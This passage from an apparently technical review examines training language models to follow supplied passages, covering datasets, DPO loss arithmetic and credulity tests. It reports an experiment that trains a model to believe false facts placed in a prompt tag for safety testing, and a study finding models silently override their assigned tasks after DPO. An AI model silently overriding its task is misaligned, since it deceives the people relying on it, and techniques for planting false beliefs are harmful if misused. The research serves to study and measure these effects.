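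**The model's own answer without the passage.** Eliciting this answer with the procedure of Xie and colleagues shows what the model actually remembers. The answer is often wrong, at least outside the most popular subjects. On PopQA without a passage, GPT-4 answered 50.8% of the questions correctly and Llama 2 7B 24.1%.

A model's wrong memories are useful for building pairs because the passage that contradicts them can be true. When asked who produced the 1963 film *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT's answer from memory was Martin Ransohoff. The conflicting passage named Otto Preminger, who did produce it. A preference pair made from this example would reward the model for both following the passage and answering correctly. Xie and colleagues did not train on such pairs, but their procedure can be used to find examples for them.

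Some attention heads, known as retrieval heads, copy information from the input into the answer. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes RHIO, a method that masks these heads to produce unfaithful answers. The researchers masked the 100 strongest retrieval heads in Llama 2 models by setting their attention weights to zero. This lowered the 7B chat model's faithfulness score, as measured by an automatic checker, from 80 to 36. Masking 100 other heads at random lowered it only to 77.

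The masked models still had the documents in their input but made less use of them. The researchers sorted samples of the errors by hand and found a mix similar to the intact model's. The most common error was an answer that was partly supported and partly made up.

They then compared masking with other ways of producing bad answers. Swapping names or relations in a good answer brought only marginal improvement, and prompting the model to write an unfaithful answer also worked less well than masking. Each of the two models learned more from its own masked answers than from the other model's. Masking 100 heads worked better than masking 50 or 150, and they suspect that with 150 heads masked the answers became too incoherent to learn from.

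The result for swapped names is a reason for caution about ConFiQA, whose two answers differ only in their names, though the settings are quite different. RHIO uses genuine documents and paragraph-length answers, and it doesn't use DPO. It fine-tunes the model on good and bad answers together, with a control token before each answer to mark it as good or bad. This raised the 7B model's average faithfulness to 80.0, from 73.0 with fine-tuning on good answers alone, and a change to the decoding method raised it further, to 82.4. The full method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on three of the five test sets by the measures of overall quality, which compare answers with human-written references.

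Because the documents in RHIO are unedited, training does not systematically push the model away from the truth. The documents don't support a masked model's claim, which sets it apart even if it happens to be true.

### Faithfulness-QA

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built a set of 99,094 items, compared with 18,000 in ConFiQA. The items are edited from two existing question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with about half from each. An AI research agent carried out the project from the idea to the draft paper, and the human researchers supervised and checked it. Building the set took about five and a half hours on an ordinary processor.

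The software first collected 76,953 names, dates and numbers from the SQuAD passages and sorted them into eight types. For each question, it looked for a named item in the passage that matched the answer. It then drew a replacement of the same type and of roughly similar length, and substituted it everywhere in the passage. A final filter discarded an item if

- the replacement was missing from the edited passage, or had already appeared in the original one,
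- the passage had not changed or was shorter than 50 characters,
- the original name occurred more than ten times, or
- the replacement was a single character.

Filtering kept 56.7% of the 174,640 questions. Of the dropped questions, 64% were removed because the answer was something other than a named entity, such as a descriptive phrase. The dataset therefore trains a model to follow passages about names, dates and quantities, but doesn't cover explanations.

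Each item stores the original and edited passages with both answers, so turning the set into preference pairs would take little work, and the rejected answer would again be the true one. Ju and colleagues suggest other uses, such as fine-tuning on the answers that follow the passage, but left all training experiments to later work. No result yet shows that training on this set improves a model.

They checked 200 random items for whether the replacement was present, the original was gone, the passage had changed and its length was reasonable. All 200 passed, but a perfect score was close to guaranteed because the filter had already enforced two of these conditions and replacing every occurrence takes care of a third. The sample also came only from the SQuAD half.

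Both flawed examples they print come from the TriviaQA half. One passage says the American actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the same replacement turns a baseball team into the Amritsar White Sox. In the other, the new answer to a question about the rufiyaa is Sri Lanka, but the passage printed as edited still says the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. A model trained on that item would have to give an answer that the quoted sentence contradicts. One possible cause is that the matching step also accepts a longer name that contains the answer, so the software may have replaced the longer name and left the shorter one.

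Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the software does not update pronouns or abbreviations and does not test whether the edited passage makes sense. It also does not check whether a model has memorized the original fact. About a third of the answers in the SQuAD half are dates or numbers, many of which a model may never have memorized. In those cases, the edited passage would not conflict with the model's memory, and the model would have been unlikely to give the "stubborn" answer anyway.

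### Cues a model could learn instead of reading

Training changes a model in whatever way lowers the loss. If some feature other than the passage's meaning always goes with the preferred answer, the model can learn that feature. Edited passages and ready-made answers offer several:

- *A name of the right type.* GPT-4's instructions for ConFiQA's descriptions required the object to appear in the text but did not explicitly require the text to state the relation. In one published passage, the video game *God of War Ragnarök* is "set in the United Kingdom", and the question asks for its country of origin. The setting does not answer that question, yet the answer that counts as faithful is the United Kingdom. A model can do well on such items by picking out any country in the passage.
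- *Repetition.* When the software replaces every mention, the new name can become unusually frequent. A passage about the Indian prime minister Lal Bahadur Shastri mentions Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, five times. Choosing the most repeated name would be enough to find the answer.
- *Clumsy wording.* Phrases like "Amritsar, Illinois" reveal that someone has edited the passage. If a developer later adds genuine passages that call for a different behaviour, the model could tell the two kinds apart by their style and never compare their content.
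- *Length and format.* If the preferred answer is a template and the rejected one comes from the model, they will differ in style, and the model can lower the loss just by adopting the preferred style.

Developers can control the last of these directly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses only pairs whose answers differ in length by at most 10%. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, shortens preferred answers or removes their headings and bullet points to detect whether a model relies on these features.

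The true answer is always the rejected one in ConFiQA, so a model could lower the loss just by avoiding the answer it has memorized. Better editing can't remove this cue. Goyal and colleagues attributed their model's drop on SQuAD to similar behavior. The fix is to include pairs in which the preferred answer is true, such as the one about *The Cardinal*.

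## Training on the pairs and what it achieves

DPO training calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the two existing answers in a pair, without having the model generate any answers itself. It then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Bi and colleagues processed four pairs at a time and updated the weights after every eight batches, so each update averaged the effects of 32 pairs.

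### One pair in numbers

The Bobby Moore pair can illustrate the loss, with invented probabilities and $\beta$ set to 0.1. This $\beta$ is realistic, since *Breaking the Chain* (2026) used it to train models for a related kind of faithfulness. The probability of a whole answer is usually tiny, so it is easier to work with its natural logarithm, measured in nats. Adding one nat makes an answer about 2.7 times more likely.

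Suppose the untrained model gives the preferred answer, which ends in Željko Komšić, a log-probability of −7 nats (0.09%). It gives the rejected answer, which ends in Charles III, −4 nats (1.8%). Neither answer has gained or lost anything yet, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Training then moves the weights in this direction:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta \, w \, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

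The term in square brackets is the change to the model's weights that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The number $w$ is how much the pair counts in the update, and it starts at 0.5.

After many updates, suppose the preferred answer has risen to −2 nats (14%) and the rejected one has fallen to −19 nats (about six in a billion). The gains are then +5 and −15, and the rest follows:

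- The gap between the gains is 5 − (−15) = 20 nats, which $\beta$ scales down to 2.
- The loss is $-\log \sigma(2)$, about 0.127.
- The pair's weight is $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12, so the pair pushes on the model about a quarter as hard as it did at the start.

Three quarters of the gap comes from making the true answer less likely. Raising the probability of the preferred answer could have added at most 7 nats, because that probability would then have reached 100%.

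| Gap between the gains | Loss, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Weight, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Weight, $\beta$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 nats | 0.513 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a study of summarization, sets $\beta$ to 0.5, at which the weight falls to 0.12 when the gap is only 4 nats. Training with a small $\beta$ therefore keeps lowering the probability of the true answer long after training with a larger one would have mostly stopped.

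Pairs on which the model's preference shifts easily soon have little influence on training, so later updates come mostly from pairs on which it has barely shifted. These pairs probably involve the facts the model remembers most firmly. *KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese open model, and found that before training, the more probability the model assigned to its remembered answer, the less often it followed a passage that contradicted that answer. After supervised training and DPO, this relation was much weaker but still present.

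### Copying satisfies every pair

A model can satisfy all the pairs in a one-sided set by copying whatever answer the passage contains, without judging whether the passage is true.

Unlike this copier, an ideal fact-checker follows accurate passages and otherwise answers from reliable knowledge. If training has opened a gap of 20 nats on every pair, in the direction each model's policy favours, the copier's loss is 0.127. The fact-checker's loss is 2.127, because the passage in ConFiQA is always false on the point in question and the fact-checker therefore always favours the rejected answer. Doubting a passage for any reason raises the loss, so a model that follows passages only when they look credible would have a loss somewhere in between, depending on how many of the edits looked absurd to it.

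Adding pairs with true passages, such as the one about *The Cardinal*, would stop the model from learning to avoid the truth, but the copier would satisfy these pairs too. Only pairs whose preferred answer differs from the passage's can distinguish the two models. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) includes such pairs and keeps the standard DPO loss.

The loss doesn't guarantee copying, because a model can satisfy the pairs in other ways, for example by ignoring the passage and making "Charles III" less likely everywhere. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) found something similar, mostly in models that answer questions about images. It compared the full input with a degraded one to measure how much the input contributed to a model's preference for the better answer. Under existing DPO-style methods, the contribution stayed close to zero, and the lower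 it was, the more often the model described objects that weren't in the picture. The paper's proposed fix adds a loss term that rewards dependence on the input, and it also helped in text-only tests.

Zhang and colleagues' trained models had evidently not absorbed the passages' claims as facts. Without a passage, they gave the conflicting answers from the training data only 4.7% of the time for Baichuan2-7B and 4.3% for Llama2-13B, about one percentage point more than after supervised training alone. The test could not show whether true answers had become less likely. Bi and colleagues also tested their models without passages, on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and found little change.

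DPO can also strengthen the opposite habit if the pairs favour it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how often the Tulu-3 models silently overrode their assigned task at each stage of general training. On safety-related prompts, the rate for the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 6.2% after SFT to 46.9% after DPO. With the safety data removed, SFT contributed 8.7 percentage points and DPO added another 11.5. The paper traces part of the problem to the preference data and notes that another method trained on the same signal could pick up the same habit.

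### What Context-DPO achieved

Bi and colleagues trained four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 and 2024 and now well behind current ones. They scored the responses in four ways:

- $P_c$ is the share of responses that give the passage's answer, leaving out those that deny it or also give the original answer.
- $P_o$ is the share that give the original, true answer.
- $M_R$ is the memorization ratio, as in Longpre and colleagues' work.
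- $EM$ is the share that consist of the passage's answer and nothing else, so it depends heavily on how tersely a model replies.

The most informative of these is $P_c$, shown here in per cent before and after training on ConFiQA's three sets.

| Model | One fact (QA) | Chain, one false fact (MR) | Chain, all facts false (MC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 45.4 → 54.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 |
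| Llama3-8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 30.6 → 54.6 | 21.7 → 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 21.7 → 48.7 | 14.1 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 21.7 → 61.2 | 10.0 → 54.9 |

Every model improved greatly on single facts. Qwen2-7B went from following a quarter of the passages to three quarters, and the share of its responses that gave the true answer fell from 43.3% to 11.6%.

The chains were harder, and even after training no model followed the passage in more than 62% of these items. Llama2-7B improved by only 9 points on the MR set, although the share of responses giving the original answer fell from 26.8% to 11.3%. The share matching neither answer grew from 27.8% to 34.4%. One would expect this if the loss made the rejected answer less likely faster than it made the preferred one more likely. Some responses may also have used the false fact and then gone wrong later in the chain. The share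 matching neither answer shrank in the other three models, so the increase does not seem to be a general effect.

The paper's headline figures are relative improvements, averaged over the three sets: 35% for Llama2-7B, 78% for Llama3-8B, 151% for Mistral-7B and 280% for Qwen2-7B. Relative figures make gains look larger for models that start low. Much of Qwen2-7B's 280% comes from the MC set, where a rise from 10.0% to 54.9% is a relative improvement of 449%.

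The headline gain of 78% for Llama3-8B also doesn't match the results table, where the model's gains are 95%, 78% and 125%, an average of about 99%. The 78% seems to describe the MR set alone. One passage of the paper credits the number to Llama2-13B, for which the table has no trained version. Bi and colleagues repeat the 78% for Llama3-8B on their project page, but their 2025 abstract gives only the range, 35% to 280%, which the error doesn't affect. The other three headline figures agree with the table.

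Gains on ConFiQA may overstate what the models learned, because the training pairs came from the same benchmark. The description of the experiments does not explain how the researchers kept test items separate from training items, so their results on two other datasets are more persuasive.

One was a version of Natural Questions with substituted answers. Here a response counted as following the passage if it contained the substituted answer, even if it also named the original. By this looser measure, the four models followed the passage in 51% to 61% of responses before training and 89% to 98% after. Before training, 60.7% of Llama3-8B's responses contained the substitute and 69.5% contained the original, so at least 30% contained both. After training, only 8.5% contained the original.

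The other dataset, MQuAKE, has no retrieved passages. The prompt states a changed fact, such as Jared Kushner being a citizen of Canada, and asks a question that depends on it, such as the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen (the expected answer is Ottawa). Training raised the four models' average accuracy from 59.7% to 73.1% with one worked example in the prompt, and from 68.0% to 81.7% with five. The tendency to defer to the input therefore carried over from encyclopedia-style passages to single statements supplied by a user.

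Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, retested Context-DPO while developing a rival method, and their results make the gains on single facts look much smaller. They counted a response as correct if the expected answer appeared anywhere in it. By that measure, Llama-3-8B scored 81.9% on ConFiQA's single facts without special training, and Context-DPO raised it to 89.6%. Bi and colleagues had reported 35.8% for the same model before Context-DPO.

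The stricter scoring could explain most of this difference. In Bi and colleagues' results, 35.8% of the untrained model's responses followed the passage and another 44.3% contained the original answer, for a total of 80.1%. That is close to 81.9%, as we would expect if most responses containing the original answer also mentioned the passage's answer to dispute it, as in "J.R.R. Tolkien, not Hikaru Nakamura". In that case, the untrained model usually found the passage's answer but disagreed with it, and training on single facts mainly removed the disagreement. That is the desired result if the model is meant to follow the passage strictly, but the untrained response was better if the aim is to answer truthfully or report conflicts.

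Wang and colleagues tested three models on chains in which every fact was false, and the gains held up under the looser measure for two of them. Llama-3-8B rose from 33.7% to 71.7% and Mistral-7B from 27.8% to 51.5%, but Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 40.2% to 47.0%. These results support the view that training improved the models' use of passages, because following several linked false facts requires more than mentioning one name.

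On MemoTrap, which includes instructions to end a familiar saying with an unexpected word, Context-DPO changed the scores by about a point or less in either direction. This fits Goyal and colleagues' result on altered sayings. They also reported a large drop on genuine SQuAD passages, but with Context-DPO all three models gained between 1.5 and 1.7 points there.

### DPO against supervised fine-tuning

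Bi and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the same preferred answers and found that SFT had almost no effect. On single facts, SFT raised Qwen2-7B from 24.0% to 24.8% and Mistral-7B from 39.3% to 39.4%. Its largest gain was 1.7 points, for Llama2-7B, compared with 30.8 for DPO. They conclude that SFT fails to generalise the aim of the training, whereas comparing two answers gives the model a clearer signal.

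The results in *KnowPO* are in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues built their data from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose documents don't always contain the answer. Each input had four documents in random order. In some inputs, one document supported an answer that conflicted with the model's memory, and the model was supposed to follow the document. In others, no document helped, and the model was supposed to answer from memory. The rejected answer was either the model's remembered answer, when it should have followed the document, or a wrong item that GPT-4 had picked out of the documents.

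The full method runs SFT first and then DPO. The researchers also ran each stage alone to see what it contributed. The table shows how often the models followed the conflicting document, in per cent. KNOT and RGB are question sets from other groups, and RGB is in Chinese.

| Model and test | Untrained | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B, SQuAD 2.0 | 43.5 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
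| Llama2-13B, SQuAD 2.0 | 52.7 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 76.1 |
| Baichuan2-7B, KNOT | 26.4 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| Llama2-13B, KNOT | 49.7 | 70.3 | 69.4 | 77.0 |
| Baichuan2-7B, RGB | 65.0 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| Llama2-13B, RGB | 69.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 83.5 |

On the main test, SFT alone produced about three quarters of the total gain for Baichuan2-7B and nearly all of it for Llama2-13B. DPO then added 0.15 points for Llama2-13B, which is within the margin of error, but it added between 3.5 and 6.8 points on the other two sets and 3.6 points on a set of Chinese medical questions. For Baichuan2-7B, DPO helped most on the main test and almost not at all on the medical questions, where SFT had already reached 95.7%. The two methods also work about equally well alone, so the models seem to learn mostly the same thing from each.

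Several differences between the two studies could explain why SFT failed in one and succeeded in the other.

Bi and colleagues most likely undertrained their SFT baseline. Training on many examples in the same format as the test would normally have some effect, yet on ConFiQA even the share of exact matches moved by at most 0.4 points. They describe the format of the baseline's training data but give no learning rate or number of steps. Li and colleagues' KAFT, which also trained by imitation, had already made a large difference two years earlier.

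Much of SFT's training signal also goes to wording, because SFT raises the probability of every word in the preferred answer, including template phrases such as "is a citizen of", which chat models seldom produce unprompted. DPO acts mainly on the few words that differ between the two answers, such as "States" and "Kingdom" in the Bobby Moore pair. With enough training, SFT should achieve the same result, since making "States" likelier after "United" necessarily makes "Kingdom" less likely. A short run may teach little beyond the template.

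The answers in *KnowPO* may also be easier to learn by imitation. Zhang and colleagues rewrote them so that each begins by either citing the supplied knowledge or stating that it does not answer the question. The model therefore chooses between passage and memory in the first few words, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

Evidence from other papers is mixed. *SFAD* (2026) tested small models on 200 held-out knowledge conflicts and found that SFT left them heavily dependent on memory, while DPO on the same kind of data changed their behaviour. Pairs from its own editing procedure also worked better than ConFiQA's on every measure, which suggests that some of Context-DPO's limits come from its data. However, the method in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) outscored Context-DPO on both ConFiQA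 and substituted Natural Questions without using DPO. It works with models that divide their computation among many sub-networks, called experts, and fine-tunes those that matter most for using the passage.

SFT can also make a model follow passages, and it is a reasonable first step before DPO. A poorly built DPO stage can undo what SFT has achieved. When Zhang and colleagues ran their full method without the rewriting that matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, the models followed the conflicting document only 54.5% of the time for Baichuan2-7B and 61.4% for Llama2-13B, both about 15 points or more below SFT alone with matched answers. The remembered answers tended to be longer than the passage-based ones, and the models had learned to prefer length.

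### Several rejected answers, and a loss that uses attention

Later work has changed the recipe in two main ways, by adding rejected answers and by altering the loss.

Lakara and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from several bad answers than from one, using summarization and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. To make the bad answers, they took a good summary, replaced names and other details with false ones, and then rewrote one or more sentences to include claims that the source did not support. GPT-4o then judged the share of statements in each trained model's summaries that the source supported.

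For the smallest model, that share was 0.72 without training, 0.73 after SFT and 0.77 after ordinary DPO with one rejected summary. With three rejected summaries per input it was 0.73 or 0.74, whether the researchers averaged the three inside the loss, ranked the good summary above all of them at once, or split them into separate pairs. They conclude that using fewer rejected summaries works better.

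However, the extra rejected summaries were also cruder, with half or more of the text rewritten, so the damage may have come from their quality rather than their number. In a separate comparison, the smallest model reached 0.77 when the rejected summaries combined false details with a single rewritten sentence, but only 0.71 when the rewriting was heavy. A model can recognise an obviously bad answer without checking it against the source. By the same reasoning, plausible replacements would work better than absurd ones in edited passages.

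The advantage of DPO over SFT also shrank as the models grew, from 0.04 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 1.5 billion and none at 3 and 7 billion. But the larger models had little room to improve, since the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.95 before any training. Summaries of genuine documents rarely require a model to contradict something it has firmly memorized, so these results may not carry over to knowledge conflicts.

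REFO, Wang and colleagues' method, replaces fixed pairs with answers from the model itself. Each round starts with 1,000 questions and documents from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. The model answers each question once with the document and once without it. The answer written with the document is preferred and the other is rejected. A separate model scores how well the document supports each answer, and the researchers drop pairs whose scores are too close. They then train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO. The improved model answers the questions again, and its new answers become the preferred ones, while the previous model's answers become the rejected ones. The cycle runs five times.

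As in RHIO, the documents are unedited, so the training doesn't systematically push the model away from the truth. A model that simply copied its documents would satisfy these pairs too, since a false document in the collection would produce a false preferred answer. But REFO raises scores without using invented facts. On substituted Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B scored 73.5% untrained, 82.8% after Context-DPO and 90.1% after REFO. REFO also beat Context-DPO on SQuAD for all three models, and on MemoTrap, where Context-DPO had made almost no difference. Context-DPO beat plain REFO in only two comparisons, both on ConFiQA's chains with Qwen2.5-7B (47.0% against 43.2% when every fact was false, and 66.8% against 65.1% when only one was). REFO builds its pairs from ordinary questions and documents, while Context-DPO needs specially edited passages.

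A variant of REFO changes the loss as well. It draws on the lookback ratio, which compares how much attention a model pays to the passage with how much it pays to the words it has already written. Given a passage that credits season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* with 775 episodes, Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 0.45 before training and 0.75 after it. The variant uses this ratio to scale $\beta$ separately for each pair:

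$$\beta_{\text{pair}} = \beta \times \left(\frac{\text{lookback ratio of the preferred answer}}{\text{average ratio in the dataset}}\right)^{k}$$

The exponent $k$ is 3 for the Llama and Mistral models and 7 for Qwen. With $k = 3$, $\beta$ rises by a factor of 1.73 if the ratio for a preferred answer is 20% above average, and falls to about half if it is 20% below. Early in training, a pair with the higher ratio therefore counts more than three times as much as a pair with the lower one.

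This sped up the early rounds but did not reliably improve the final result. On substituted Natural Questions, the variant's final score was higher than plain REFO's for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B but lower for Llama-3-8B. On MemoTrap, Mistral-7B's score fell from 54.8% to 42.7% with the variant. The attention figures don't show that a model evaluates what it reads. In the example, the passage's claim of 775 episodes is plainly wrong, and the higher ratio means only that the model attended to it more.

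### The effect on following instructions

Training on passages can damage a model's other abilities. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on question answering and summarization with supplied documents. The model's score for faithfulness to the documents rose from 0.43 to 0.82 on summaries and full-sentence answers, but its score for following open-ended instructions, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

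Part of the fall came from shorter replies, because answers in the training data were often only a few words long. Among replies of similar length before and after training, the score still fell by 22%, compared with 37% overall. Conversely, a model the researchers had first trained on documents lost a third of its faithfulness on the same kinds of task when they then trained it on general instructions.

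Mixing the two kinds of data brought the instruction score back to 0.75 with almost no loss of faithfulness. Wu and colleagues then had the model trained on this mixture write several answers to each of a sample of prompts, scored them automatically for faithfulness, instruction following and accuracy, and trained it further on the best. With only 2,000 such examples, the instruction score reached 0.77 and faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers reached 0.92.

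This was supervised training on ordinary documents, so the result doesn't transfer directly to DPO on edited passages. Wang and colleagues' retest is a closer check. It used FollowBench, which adds constraints to an instruction one at a time and counts how many levels in a row a model satisfies. Scores changed little after Context-DPO, falling from 2.75 levels to 2.65 for Llama-3-8B and from 2.90 to 2.89 for Qwen2.5-7B, and rising from 2.32 to 2.52 for Mistral-7B.

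Other methods in the same comparison did far worse. Trust-Align, which trains models to cite their sources and to refuse questions the documents don't answer, lowered Llama-3-8B from 2.75 levels to 0.06. ChatQA, another method for answering from documents, lowered it to 1.09. Context-DPO's short, narrow training seems to leave general abilities mostly intact, at least in models of this size. Developers who train on passages in other ways have good reason to include ordinary instructions in their training data.

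## Testing whether the trained model believes false passages

Bi and colleagues judged Context-DPO mainly by $P_c$, the share of responses that give the passage's answer. Every ConFiQA passage is false on the point in question, so $P_c$ is also the share of responses that repeat a falsehood. Training tripled Qwen2-7B's $P_c$ on single facts, which means the model repeated three times as many false claims. That is an improvement if the model should follow passages strictly, but a loss if it should answer truthfully.

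The test should look for credulity, which means adopting a passage's false claim when the task was to answer truly and the model had stored knowledge or other reasons to doubt the claim. A model isn't credulous if it repeats a false passage because the user asked what the passage says, or if it has no stored knowledge of the fact and no other reason to doubt the text. ConFiQA's inputs don't specify the task, so the same response can come from a model that treats the question as being about the passage and would still give the true answer if asked for it, or from a model that no longer tends to doubt passages.

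*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of techniques for changing how models use passages, scores every response for both agreement with the passage and accuracy. Some of its passages are single false sentences, such as one saying that the White Stripes originated in Bristol (the band is from Detroit). The table compares a bare default prompt with a prompt selected for each model from a set of twelve.

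| Model | Follows the false sentence, default → selected prompt | Gives the true answer, default → selected prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% → 100% | 95.3% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7% → 95.6% | 72.7% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 4.9% → 95.3% | 81.0% → 3.2% |

GPT-4.1 mini had the same weights under both prompts, so it still had the true answers stored when it gave none of them. The selected prompt changed how the model interpreted its task. Context-DPO may have done something similar. If so, a different instruction should bring the true answers back. Alternatively, Context-DPO may have made the model trust passages regardless of the instruction. $P_c$ would look the same in either case.

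Hagström and colleagues count following a false passage as correct because the passages imitate facts that have changed since training. Averaged over their three kinds of passage, the selected prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 64.8 to 92.8, while the model's average accuracy fell from 96.2% to 60.6%.

### Why the TruthfulQA check doesn't settle it

Bi and colleagues checked whether their training had made the models less truthful. They used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with three accuracy measures. Across the four models and three measures, scores fell by about 0.6 points on average, with changes ranging from a 2.16-point drop for Llama2-7B to a 0.68-point gain for Qwen2-7B. The researchers concluded that the gain in faithfulness was "decoupled" from the models' factual ability, and recommended this kind of training as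 a standard part of alignment.

The check makes it unlikely that training erased much of what the models knew, but it doesn't test whether they believe false passages, because it gives them none to read. A model that copied every passage it received could pass with an unchanged score. KnowPO's test for retained falsehoods also ran without passages, so it has the same gap.

A recent AI safety experiment shows how wide this gap can be. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted to make a model accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, because safety researchers sometimes need a model to hold a false belief during a test. They generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false fact as true, put the fact in the tag before each document, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the result. They then tested the model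 on false facts it had not seen in training, and counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as the source.

The belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained models scored within noise of the original on the general benchmarks MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K. When the tag was absent, the model trained at the learning rate the researchers chose gave the false answers no more often than the original did. Tests without a false fact in the input would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with it.

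Sutradhar and Roger designed their data to produce this result. They used supervised training on documents and presented the facts in a reserved tag, so their experiment doesn't show whether DPO on edited passages has the same effect. It does show that a model can learn a general habit of accepting false input, which extends to facts it never trained on.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for belief inside the model, using the Jacobian lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model answered. In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the tagged fact was false. In the trained model, false facts looked like true ones by this measure. The same method could help distinguish a Context-DPO model that repeats a passage while internally representing it as false from one that shows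 no sign of doing so. The method is new, and they tested it only on small models.

A direct test would give a Context-DPO model false passages and tell it to answer truthfully. Bi and colleagues did not report one, and nobody else seems to have published one. The REFO paper's retest of Context-DPO also rewarded agreement with edited passages. Huang and colleagues tested a DPO-trained model on several styles of wrong passage, but they had built its training pairs to teach it when to doubt. The evidence on whether Context-DPO models believe false passages is therefore indirect.

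### Fine-tuning on counterfactual questions

The closest controlled experiment, in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), used hypothetical questions such as "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", the model must accept the premise about Paris and still use its own knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

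They first tested commercial and open models on yes/no questions about causes, where guessing scores 50%. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 with reasoning, and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on 160 worked examples.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Rain causes flooding. Does rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75%, about 90% after fine-tuning |
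| Contradicts what the model knows | Rain causes deserts to expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50%, slightly better after fine-tuning |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain lead to flooding? | High, and higher for GPT-4o after fine-tuning |

The open model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar pattern, except that fine-tuning made it worse when the premise was irrelevant.

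Yamin and colleagues suspected that commercial models' several rounds of training, which reward agreement with known facts, make them less likely to follow text that contradicts those facts. Consistent with this, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* found that more capable models were less faithful to content they disagreed with. For Llama 3.1, the shortfall in faithfulness was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points at 70 billion.

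To remove this influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial world. The world is a random network of entities joined by relations, with each entity and each relation a single token. A model saw every direct fact and some of the two-step facts that follow from them, and training continued until it could work out two-step facts it had not seen. Then they fine-tuned it on questions with a changed premise. The entities these questions started from came from a random-looking fifth of the network, to imitate the narrowness of ordinary fine-tuning. The questions fell into three equal groups:

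- *The premise changes the first step.* If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? The model takes Spain from the premise and the language from memory.
- *The premise changes the second step.* This is the Eiffel Tower question, in which the model must recall that the tower is in Paris before it can tell that the premise matters.
- *The premise is irrelevant.* If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The model should ignore the premise and answer France.

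The model first learned the shortcut of repeating the entity named in the premise. This gave high accuracy when the premise changed the second step, because the named entity is always the answer in those cases. Accuracy on that group fell as training continued. The model did not learn when to use the premise, and it never did well on irrelevant premises, even though they made up a third of the training data.

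A control experiment showed that further training doesn't always damage the model's knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned the same kind of model to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary factual questions, it reached 100% accuracy. When they mixed counterfactual examples into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy on even the worst of the three groups approached 100%, and did so faster if a special token marked those examples. They suggest that updates from counterfactual questions may interfere with stored knowledge when they come after the original training.

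Yamin and colleagues' model over-relied on its input even though copying was wrong at least a third of the time in its training data. Copying is never wrong in ConFiQA's pairs, so a model trained on such one-sided pairs may also over-rely on its input.

The comparison is limited, though. The study's toy models learned by imitation, whereas Context-DPO uses preference pairs and starts from a chat model that already resists false input. The task also differs, because someone who asks what would follow if Paris were in Italy wants the premise accepted, and a model that accepts it has not believed anything false. The study measured misuse of irrelevant input, which is related to credulity and might share a cause with it.

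### Other ways of making models follow passages

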